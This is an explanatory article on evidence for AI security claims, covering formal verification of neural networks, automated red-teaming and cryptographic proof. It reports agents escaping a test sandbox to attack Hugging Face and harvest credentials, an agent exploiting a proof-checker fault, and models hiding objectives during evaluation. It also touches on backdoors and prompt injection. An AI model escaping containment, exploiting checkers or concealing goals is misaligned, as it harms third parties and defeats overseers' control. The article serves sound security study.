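# Formal verification, automated red-teaming and cryptographic proof as evidence about the security of AI systems

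## What would count as assurance about an AI system?

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence that other people can examine. The usual vocabulary comes from the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property under stated conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same words in its security guidance and adds that assurance comes from methods that produce credible evidence.

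By this measure, "this process sends no data outside the network" is a claim, but "the AI system is secure" is not, because it names no property and no conditions. In security work, the conditions include a threat model, which states the assumptions about who attacks, what they can reach and what they want.

AI companies mostly support their claims by testing. They give a model adversarial prompts, score the answers for harmfulness and publish the results. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and official guidelines now call for evidence that such tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Formal verification, automated red-teaming and cryptographic proof are meant to provide stronger evidence than ordinary testing. The evidence each can provide depends on which part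 of an AI system the claim is about.

### Four parts of an AI system

An AI system in use consists of a trained network, the software around it, the hardware they run on, and the process that produced them.

The network is a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme of arithmetic for combining them with an input. Large language models have billions of weights. Software cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses them to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the output is complete. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit the examples or earn good ratings, so an engineer who reads the weights learns little about what the network will do. Security here means that the outputs stay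 within stated limits for every input an attacker might choose. The best-known failure is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

The software around the model assembles its input and acts on its output. When this software lets the model search files, send messages or run code over many steps, the result is an AI agent. For this software, security has its older meaning of which files a process can read, which machines it can contact and whose permission it needs. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that understanding the code that calls a model is different from understanding how the model behaves in context. This difference also helps defenders, because an engineer can establish exactly what the code permits without knowing what the model will attempt. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*,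 locate many of the most serious risks from agents in the access to tools, data and authority that the software gives a model. Prompt injection is an attack that uses both the model and the software around it. Someone places text in material that an agent reads, to make the agent follow instructions that are not its user's.

AI systems often run on hardware that belongs to a third party. Encryption can protect weights and patient files on a disk or crossing a network, but an ordinary processor needs them unencrypted while it computes, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read or change them. Security means preventing this and ensuring that the chip computes what the program specifies.

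The fourth part, the process, runs from collecting training data through training and evaluation to release and later updates. An attacker who slips material into the training data can plant a behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. An insider can swap the weights for a different set after the evaluation. Security here means that the system's history is what its developer says it is. Dykstra recalls a warning from four decades ago, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a doctored compiler to show that an attacker can hide unwanted behaviour in the layer that nobody inspects.

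The people who supervise an agent fall outside these four parts, although a claim about the whole system may well depend on them.

### Three kinds of evidence

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set. A successful automated red-teaming search finds one input on which the system fails, and a cryptographic proof concerns one computation that has already happened.

Formal verification is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a formal statement of the property and the inputs and conditions it covers. Checking every input individually is infeasible, even on a finite machine. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that a computer with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ possible states, and real computers have billions of bits. Verification usually avoids checking each case by using an invariant, a condition that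 is true at the start and that no single step of the program can break.

Suppose a gateway may let at most *L* bytes out of a network. It keeps a running total *s*, starting at zero. Before forwarding a packet of *n* bytes, it checks whether *s* + *n* ≤ *L*. If so, it forwards the packet and adds *n* to *s*. Otherwise, it drops the packet and leaves *s* unchanged. At the start, *s* ≤ *L*. If *s* ≤ *L* before the gateway handles a packet, then *s* ≤ *L* afterward, whether it forwards the packet or drops it. By induction, the total never exceeds *L* for any sequence of packets, including those no tester thought of.

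The guarantee does not cover a second cable that bypasses the gateway. It fails if the real program stores *s* in a field that wraps round to zero when full, while the proof treated *s* as an ordinary whole number. Even when the guarantee holds, *L* bytes may be enough to leak a password. Kang and Kim group such dependencies under four conditions: the program that checks the proof must accept only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also makes that match one of its tests of quality for formal evidence. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including the proof checker. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof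 language, fixed several faults in its checker that OpenAI's models had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had used one of these faults to derive a contradiction.

Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, and his theorem also rules out a universal safety checker. Engineers can still prove that some particular programs are safe, and Kang and Kim conclude that they should design systems containing agents with that proof in mind from the start.

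Automated red-teaming is the use of programs or AI models to search for inputs or actions that make a system fail. If a search finds a sequence of packets on which the gateway lets out *L* + 1 bytes, the claim is false, and anyone can rerun the sequence to confirm it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because a successful attack may exist that the search has not reached yet. Logicians call "an exploit exists" a Σ₁ statement, which one example proves, and "no exploit exists" a Π₁ statement, which no finite list of failed attacks can prove. Kang and Kim prove, under mild assumptions, that any automatic search that gives up after a calculable number of attempts will pass infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model that proposes the attempts.

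They illustrate the point with a July 2026 incident described in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI was running agents, built on an unreleased model, on hacking exercises in an isolated environment that its staff had tested and validated. The agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers and harvested credentials. The environment had passed its earlier tests, but those tests had not covered this route.

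Kang and Kim reserve the word "assurance" for statements that have a proof. The ISO definition is wider and also counts tests, inspections and audits as evidence. This seems the better usage, because Kang and Kim's theorem is about all programs at once and doesn't give the probability that a particular system will fail after ten thousand clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result can be good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Even this assumes that a model behaves the same under test as in use. Seth and Sankarapu's objection applies here, because a model that conceals an objective during evaluation leaves the same record as one with no hidden objective. Searches on language models also need a judge (the model, program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded), and a poor judge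 produces both false alarms and misses.

Cryptographic proof supports a narrower claim, that a given output came from a given program. A provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights *w* without revealing them. For an input *x*, it then returns an output *y* and a proof that the network with weights *w* produces *y* from *x*. The party checking the proof never needs to see *w*. If the proof reveals nothing about the secret inputs beyond the truth of that claim, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Unlike the argument about the gateway, cryptographic proof leaves a minute chance of forgery and usually rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

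Hardware can provide related evidence through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which code and data it has loaded. The checker must then trust the chip and its maker. Neither cryptographic proof nor attestation shows that the output is correct or harmless. A provider could prove that the committed network produced a piece of advice even if that advice was dangerous. A proof about one computation also does not rule out a second one in which the provider copies the customer's data.

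### Where experts rank these methods

Gekker and colleagues published their agenda for AI security in July 2026. Its 12 authors come from several organisations, including Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research institute RAND. They sent 30 invitations for scoping interviews, held five, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list in a workshop and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way. The team calculated each project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its average importance score by the product of its average effort estimate and one plus the number of existing efforts.

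Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing, which protects data and weights inside an isolated region of a chip while the chip works on them, fourth on importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Specifications for red-teaming rank second in its cost-effectiveness table, which leaves out one higher-scoring project because it already appears on the importance list. The red-teaming specifications score 1.27 on cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.02 for confidential computing and 0.03 for formal verification. Irregular says that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

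The workshop's headings match the three kinds of evidence only loosely. Its red-teaming is done by elite human teams who attack an AI company as a hostile state would, not by automated search. Under verification, the workshop scored provable prevention of specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying itself out of its environment, and the projects proposed there concern infrastructure more than networks. None of the 18 final priority areas is devoted to cryptographic proof of computation. The closest is confidential computing, which uses attestations.

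The exact rankings deserve little weight. Before averaging, the team converted the scores 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one expert among 14 who moves from a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by 6.4 points. The gap between confidential computing and verification was 7.5 points. An earlier poll was less favourable to verification. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas on importance and on how far $10 million would advance them. On the two measures combined, formal verification of AI systems ranked 54th of 76, with 11 raters, and confidential computing ranked 23rd, with seven. The wording may explain part of the difference, since proving things about AI systems in general is harder than blocking specific actions.

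Some of the agenda's authors also stand to gain from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of them are co-founders who hold equity. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for agents, and the disclosure statement lists formal verification among the recommendations that could expand the company's market. RAND told independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias in the paper's method and recommendations.

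### A hospital and four claims

Suppose that a hospital uses an agent built on a large language model. The agent reads referral letters and other documents, looks up patient records and drafts replies for the staff. A cloud provider hosts it on its own machines, and evaluators tested the model before the hospital signed the contract. Anyone who can send the hospital a letter can put text in front of the agent. The hospital's managers cannot inspect the data centre or make sense of the weights, and they have four claims to consider:

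- Claim A: the agent's process cannot send data outside the approved network.
- Claim B: the model that the provider serves is the one that the evaluators tested.
- Claim C: hostile text in a document will not make the agent disclose records.
- Claim D: the agent will not cause serious harm.

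## How does a program prove something about a neural network?

Claim C in the hospital example, that hostile text will not make the agent disclose records, depends on how a network responds to inputs that nobody has tried. To prove such a claim, a program needs it in mathematical form. Someone chooses a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and the claim becomes that for every *x* in *X*, the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*. Proving or refuting a statement of this form is the neural network verification problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual contest, where each task consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit.

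A verifier is a program that tries to prove such claims. It usually looks for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines verification as deciding whether a counterexample exists. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

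The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a network that assigns labels. Take an input *x*₀, such as a photograph, and a size *δ*. The set *X* contains every input that differs from *x*₀ by at most *δ* in each coordinate (each pixel, for a photograph). The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if it gives every input in *X* the same label. The network computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score, so the verifier has to show that the score for *x*₀'s label minus the score for each other label stays above zero throughout *X*. Each difference is a function of the input, so the problem becomes finding that function's lowest value over *X*.

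Failing to find a counterexample does not prove local robustness, even in a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that withstood a standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read it as a "two".

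Local robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of one input, such as a photograph, so it has to be proved separately for each input. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which covers all inputs by comparing two copies of the network, but they could prove it only for small networks.

Most networks in this literature alternate between two steps. The first is linear: it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and adds a constant. The second applies an activation function to each neuron's total, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every ReLU's input kept the same sign throughout *X*, the whole network would be a single linear function there, and finding its lowest value would be easy. Verification is difficult because some neurons' inputs can take either sign within *X*.

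### A network with two neurons

Let *a* and *b* each lie between −1 and 1, and let

*y* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) + ReLU(*a* − *b*).

Suppose that the claim to prove is that *y* never exceeds 2.5.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns something between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too high, because *a* + *b* reaches 2 only when *b* = 1, and *a* − *b* reaches 2 only when *b* = −1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same *b*.

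A linear bound keeps some of that information. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line from the point (−2, 0) to the point (2, 2), which is the line *z*/2 + 1. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

*y* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 + 1 + (*a* − *b*)/2 + 1 = *a* + 2.

The two *b* terms cancel. Since *a* is at most 1, *y* is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5, so the claim remains undecided.

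Splitting the problem into cases by the signs of the two ReLU inputs removes the approximation, because *y* is a linear expression in each case.

| *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | *y* equals | *y* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero or more | zero or more | 2*a* | 2 |
| zero or more | negative | *a* + *b* | 2 |
| negative | zero or more | *a* − *b* | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, which *y* reaches whenever *a* = 1. The claim holds, but a verifier that uses only these interval and straight-line bounds cannot prove it without branching (dividing the problem into cases).

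### Bound propagation

Verifiers apply the same ideas to networks with many layers. Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues studied, passes a box of possible values through the network one layer at a time. It stores a midpoint and a radius for each number in a layer. A linear step treats the midpoints as an ordinary input but multiplies the radii by the absolute values of the weights, so uncertainties add up and never cancel. In the small example, the radius of *a* + *b* is 1 + 1 = 2. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

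These bounds are often too loose to prove anything about an arbitrary network, because each layer loses more information about how the neurons' values depend on one another. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training objective to favour weights that keep the intervals narrow. They measured the verified error rate, which is the share of test images that the network mislabels or that the verifier fails to prove robust. For handwritten digits and changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, they cut this rate from the previous best of 3.67% to 2.23%. The method helped much less with harder images such as small colour photographs, where the rate was still 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255.

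Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which propagates straight lines instead of boxes. Suppose that earlier calculations have shown that a neuron's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. CROWN then holds the neuron between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

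With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, the upper line is *z*/2 + 1, as in the example. To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards. It substitutes the upper line for each neuron that pushes the output up and the lower line for each neuron that pushes it down. When it reaches the input, it has one linear function that lies on or above the network's output everywhere in *X*. A linear function is easy to maximise over a box, because each coordinate can be set to whichever end of its range makes the result larger. In the example, the function is *a* + 2 and its maximum is 3.

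Any slope *α* between 0 and 1 for the lower line gives a correct bound, but a poor choice can weaken it. Later versions therefore adjust the slopes by gradient methods, much as training adjusts weights. The approach also works for smooth activation functions, for which Zhang and colleagues derived suitable lines. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) tightens the bounds for the attention layers of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

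Better lines help only up to a point. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can combine the bounds on all neurons optimally. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute these optimal answers. They found that the answers did little to close the gap between the sizes of change that verifiers could prove harmless and the sizes at which attacks succeeded. The obstacle was the approximation itself, which bounds each ReLU only in terms of its own total input.

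*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit by bounding a neuron in terms of its individual inputs. In the two-neuron network, for example, *a* is at most 1, so ReLU(*a* + *b*) is at most 1 + *b* and ReLU(*a* − *b*) is at most 1 − *b*. Adding these bounds gives *y* ≤ 2 without branching.

Bounds that tie several neurons together are tighter still but take more computation. Shmuel and Katz calculate them only for a few neurons that seem likely to matter. With their method, the established verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems in 17% less time on handwritten-digit networks. In practice, verifiers combine moderately tight bounds with branching.

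### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound alternates between computing bounds and splitting the problem. For each region, the verifier first computes a quick bound. If the bound proves the claim, the region is finished. If not, the verifier runs the real network at the point where its approximation looks worst. A violation there is a real counterexample and disproves the claim. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, meaning the approximation produced it, and the verifier splits the region in two and repeats the procedure on both parts.

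In the two-neuron network, the bound *a* + 2 allows *y* = 3 at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, but running the network there gives 2, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier then splits on the sign of *a* + *b*. Where it is negative, the first ReLU returns zero and *y* is at most (*a* − *b*)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so that half needs no further splitting. Where *a* + *b* is zero or more, the bound still reaches 3, at *a* = *b* = 1, and the verifier must split again on the sign of *a* − *b*. Both resulting cases give at most 2. The proof needs three regions instead of the four in the table, and splitting only where necessary can save far more in a large network.

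The procedure is complete for ReLU networks as long as the bounding step fully accounts for the split conditions, because after enough splits no neuron is undecided and each region contains an ordinary linear problem. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several seemingly different earlier verifiers were special cases of branch-and-bound. A verifier can also split the input set, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes both kinds of split as current practice. Splitting inputs becomes impractical when there are thousands of pixels. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) split on ReLUs instead and could handle image networks on which earlier methods often failed, as they report in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*.

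Splitting some neurons removes more error than splitting others. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example with two undecided neurons, whose inputs range from −2 to 18 and from −4 to 4. Suppose the spurious counterexample puts the first neuron's input at 8 and the second's at 0. At those inputs, the upper line overshoots the true ReLU by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second, so splitting the second removes twice as much error. A rule that splits the widest range would pick the first. Li and colleagues instead choose neurons by this local error, weighted by its effect on the output, and report smaller search trees and shorter running times.

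Fast bound propagation originally could not use the condition that defines a branch. For example, in the half where *a* + *b* is negative, the verifier might need an upper bound on 2*a* + *b*. The box alone gives a bound of 3. Subtracting *a* + *b*, which is negative here, can only raise the expression, and it leaves *a*, which is at most 1, so the bound falls to 1. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) automated this step by adding or subtracting a multiple *β* of each split condition and adjusting the multiples to get the tightest bound. The method needs no linear programming and runs well on graphics chips, and Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousandfold over branch-and-bound with a linear-programming solver. α,β-CROWN, the tool built on this work, won the 2026 competition and still combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

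### Solvers and the aircraft networks

Another approach is to translate the network and the claim into constraints and give them to a general solver. Mixed-integer programming does this by adding a variable for each undecided ReLU, which is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. The solver then runs its own branch-and-bound over these variables. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, after computing tight limits with bound propagation.

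Katz and colleagues' Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. It gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repeatedly picks a violated constraint and repairs it, which may break others. It splits the problem into cases by the sign of a ReLU's input only after repairing that ReLU five times.

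Reluplex was tested on 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks advise an aircraft to hold its course or turn, and were a candidate replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. In one comparison, Reluplex answered all eight simple questions, each within 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three quickly but reached its four-hour limit on the other five, where it had to split cases.

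Katz and colleagues then checked ten safety properties. They proved, for instance, that when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions, none of the 42 networks tested reports that the way is clear. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network's output contradicted the original table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations. Reluplex could not decide one property in the time allowed.

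### Why some cases take so long

Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so *n* of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Reluplex needed far less splitting on the aircraft networks, making about 1.5 million splits in total across them for the property that required the most. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds fixed the signs of all the rest. But a verifier can't rely on this happening, because the problem is NP-complete.

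NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and anyone can check a proposed one by running the network on it. Real-valued inputs complicate this slightly, because a counterexample might have too many digits to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing argument that if any counterexample exists, at least one is short enough.

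NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Katz and colleagues showed that verification is this hard by turning a famous NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. One ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

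1 − ReLU(1 − (*p* + *q* + (1 − *r*))).

If at least one part of the clause is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, so the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. If all three parts are false, the result is 0. A final neuron adds the results for all the clauses. Its value can equal the number of clauses only if some choice makes every clause true, so a program that decides which outputs a network can reach also solves the puzzle. Further ReLUs restrict the inputs to values very close to 0 or 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found that a single layer of neurons is enough to make the problem this hard.

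This obstacle is milder than Turing's theorem about programs in general. A ReLU network of fixed size has finitely many cases, so a complete verifier always finishes eventually. But most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every instance of an NP-complete problem. If they are right, any complete verifier will be impractically slow on some networks. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The difficulty depends on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided, which in turn depends on the size of *X*, the network and how its developers trained it.

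### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far follow the computation through every layer. Randomised smoothing instead treats the network as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the now-standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Let *f* be any classifier. To label an input *x*, the smoothed classifier *g* adds random Gaussian noise to *x*, with standard deviation *σ* in each coordinate, and returns the label that *f* is most likely to give the noisy copy. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then *g* gives the same label to every input closer to *x* than the radius

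$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel by about 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by about 16 levels each.

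The theorem holds because a small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier that loses the most votes for label A when the cloud moves a distance *d* is one that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two labels, its probability of answering A falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example this limit is 0.5 × 1.28, again 0.64. No larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone. The argument needs no other facts about *f*, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this as the reason smoothing applies to any classifier without modification.

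The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network. Instead, a program runs *f* on many noisy copies of the input, counts the labels and calculates a value that $p_A$ exceeds with high confidence. Suppose that 90% of the copies get label A and that the tolerated chance of a false certificate from unlucky sampling is 0.1%. The certified radius is about 0.63 with 100,000 copies, but only about 0.38 with 100. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed roughly four times *σ*. A complete verifier for ReLU networks has no such allowance for false certificates.

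The guarantee also applies only to *g*, not to *f*. The original network may still change its answer under a tiny perturbation of *x*, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the original has proved nothing about its product. Deploying *g* means running the network many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues could make a prediction on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in 0.15 seconds, but the program declined to answer for 12% of the images. An attacker can sometimes raise that share by altering an image to bring two labels closer to a tie.

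Noise also reduces accuracy. With *σ* = 0.25, their classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. Certifying 12% of the images to a radius of 3 required *σ* = 1, which lowered the share labelled correctly to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

Randomized smoothing still takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that certification typically takes tens of thousands of noisy runs per input, and that the network usually needs special training on noisy data. Their variant does not need the special training. It replaces much of the sampling with direct calculation and cuts the computation per input by nearly a factor of ten.

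## How large a network can be verified, and does the proof hold on real hardware?

The aircraft networks that Reluplex verified in 2017 had 300 neurons each. The annual competition for verifiers is the best public record of what they can handle now. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost and publish the results.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks, each a set of related claims about one or more networks. Within a time limit, a tool can answer that a claim holds or that it fails, or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up earns nothing, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark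 gets 100, which means a benchmark with 18 claims about a large network counts as much as one with 1,080 claims about a small network.

α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2025 with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT, which adapts techniques from logic solvers, came second with 1,430.2, and the French tool PyRAT came third with 1,228.4. In July 2026 the field grew to 13 tools and the main track to 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points out of 2,400. A newcomer called Vibecheck took second place with 2,278.6. Its developers, one of whom also helps to organise the competition, had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

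The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a proof. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it. A false proof therefore receives full marks unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues record that eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and Vibecheck gave none. Anyone who relies on a proof must also trust the verifier that produced it, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

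### Size and difficulty

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks. "Proved" means it reported that the claim holds, and "refuted" means it found a counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 17 proved, 1 refuted, of 18 | 18 proved, of 18 |
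| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 proved, 29 refuted, of 200 | 127 proved, 33 refuted, of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 137 proved, 38 refuted, of 200 | 139 proved, 38 refuted, of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 43 refuted, of 45 | 36 refuted, of 45 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 125 proved, of 200 | 123 proved, of 200 |

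Many benchmarks draw their images at random, so small differences between the years mean little.

The traffic-sign networks have been in the competition's benchmarks since 2023, but no tool proved any claim about them in either year, and every claim the tools solved was refuted.

The number of weights also doesn't predict difficulty well. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled every claim about it. Some of those claims cover changes to a single pixel, while others cover changes to all 150,528 colour values in the image. The bounds leave fewer neurons undecided when few inputs vary or when the inputs vary only slightly. Another benchmark has image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 claims in 2026.

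The vision transformers have two or three layers and about 1/2,000 as many weights as VGGNet16. Each claim lets every colour value change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 claims undecided in 2026. Its developers, who proposed the benchmark, had already simplified the transformers by cutting the number of layers and attention heads and replacing one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The resulting networks label only about 60% of test images correctly.

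The comparison is not entirely fair to transformers. The VGGNet16 claims had an average time limit of 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformer claims. The benchmark also excluded images that a simple bound-propagation method could verify and those on which an attack succeeded. The success rate of about 62% therefore applies only to a deliberately hard sample.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer claims in 2026 and ranked first on that benchmark. This result deserves suspicion because ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 claims, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark was also very unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most of the images with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

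The competition's only text benchmark uses a classifier with about 4,000 weights. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark reduces the list to 30 numbers, and the classifier assigns it to one of two classes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 claims that paraphrases and misspellings do not change the class, proving 418 and refuting 662. The proofs do not cover the language model.

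Progress on some older problems has been slow. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers using the latest methods for making networks easier to verify. On small colour photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the better of two networks labelled 35.49% of test images correctly under any pixel changes of up to 8/255. Gowal and colleagues reported a corresponding figure of 32.04% in 2018.

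### Why attention is harder to bound

An attention layer lets each token draw on information from the others. In a vision transformer, the tokens are patches of the image. For a given token, the layer computes a score *s*ⱼ for every token *j*, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the average of the tokens' values using those weights. The function that converts scores into weights is called softmax:

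$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

A ReLU has one input, and splitting on its sign gives two exactly linear cases. Softmax has *K* inputs, and each weight depends on all of them. Its graph is curved, so splitting the range of a score reduces the approximation error but never removes it. The rest of the attention layer adds difficulty because it multiplies two input-dependent quantities to get each score, then multiplies the weights by values that also depend on the input.

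Suppose three tokens have values 0, 3 and 6, and earlier bounds put each $e^{s_j}$ between 1 and 2. Each weight, considered separately, lies between 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Giving the values 3 and 6 their smallest weights yields a lower bound of 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8 on the weighted average. No set of scores can reach this bound, because the first token would then need a weight of 0.6, which is above the maximum of 0.5.

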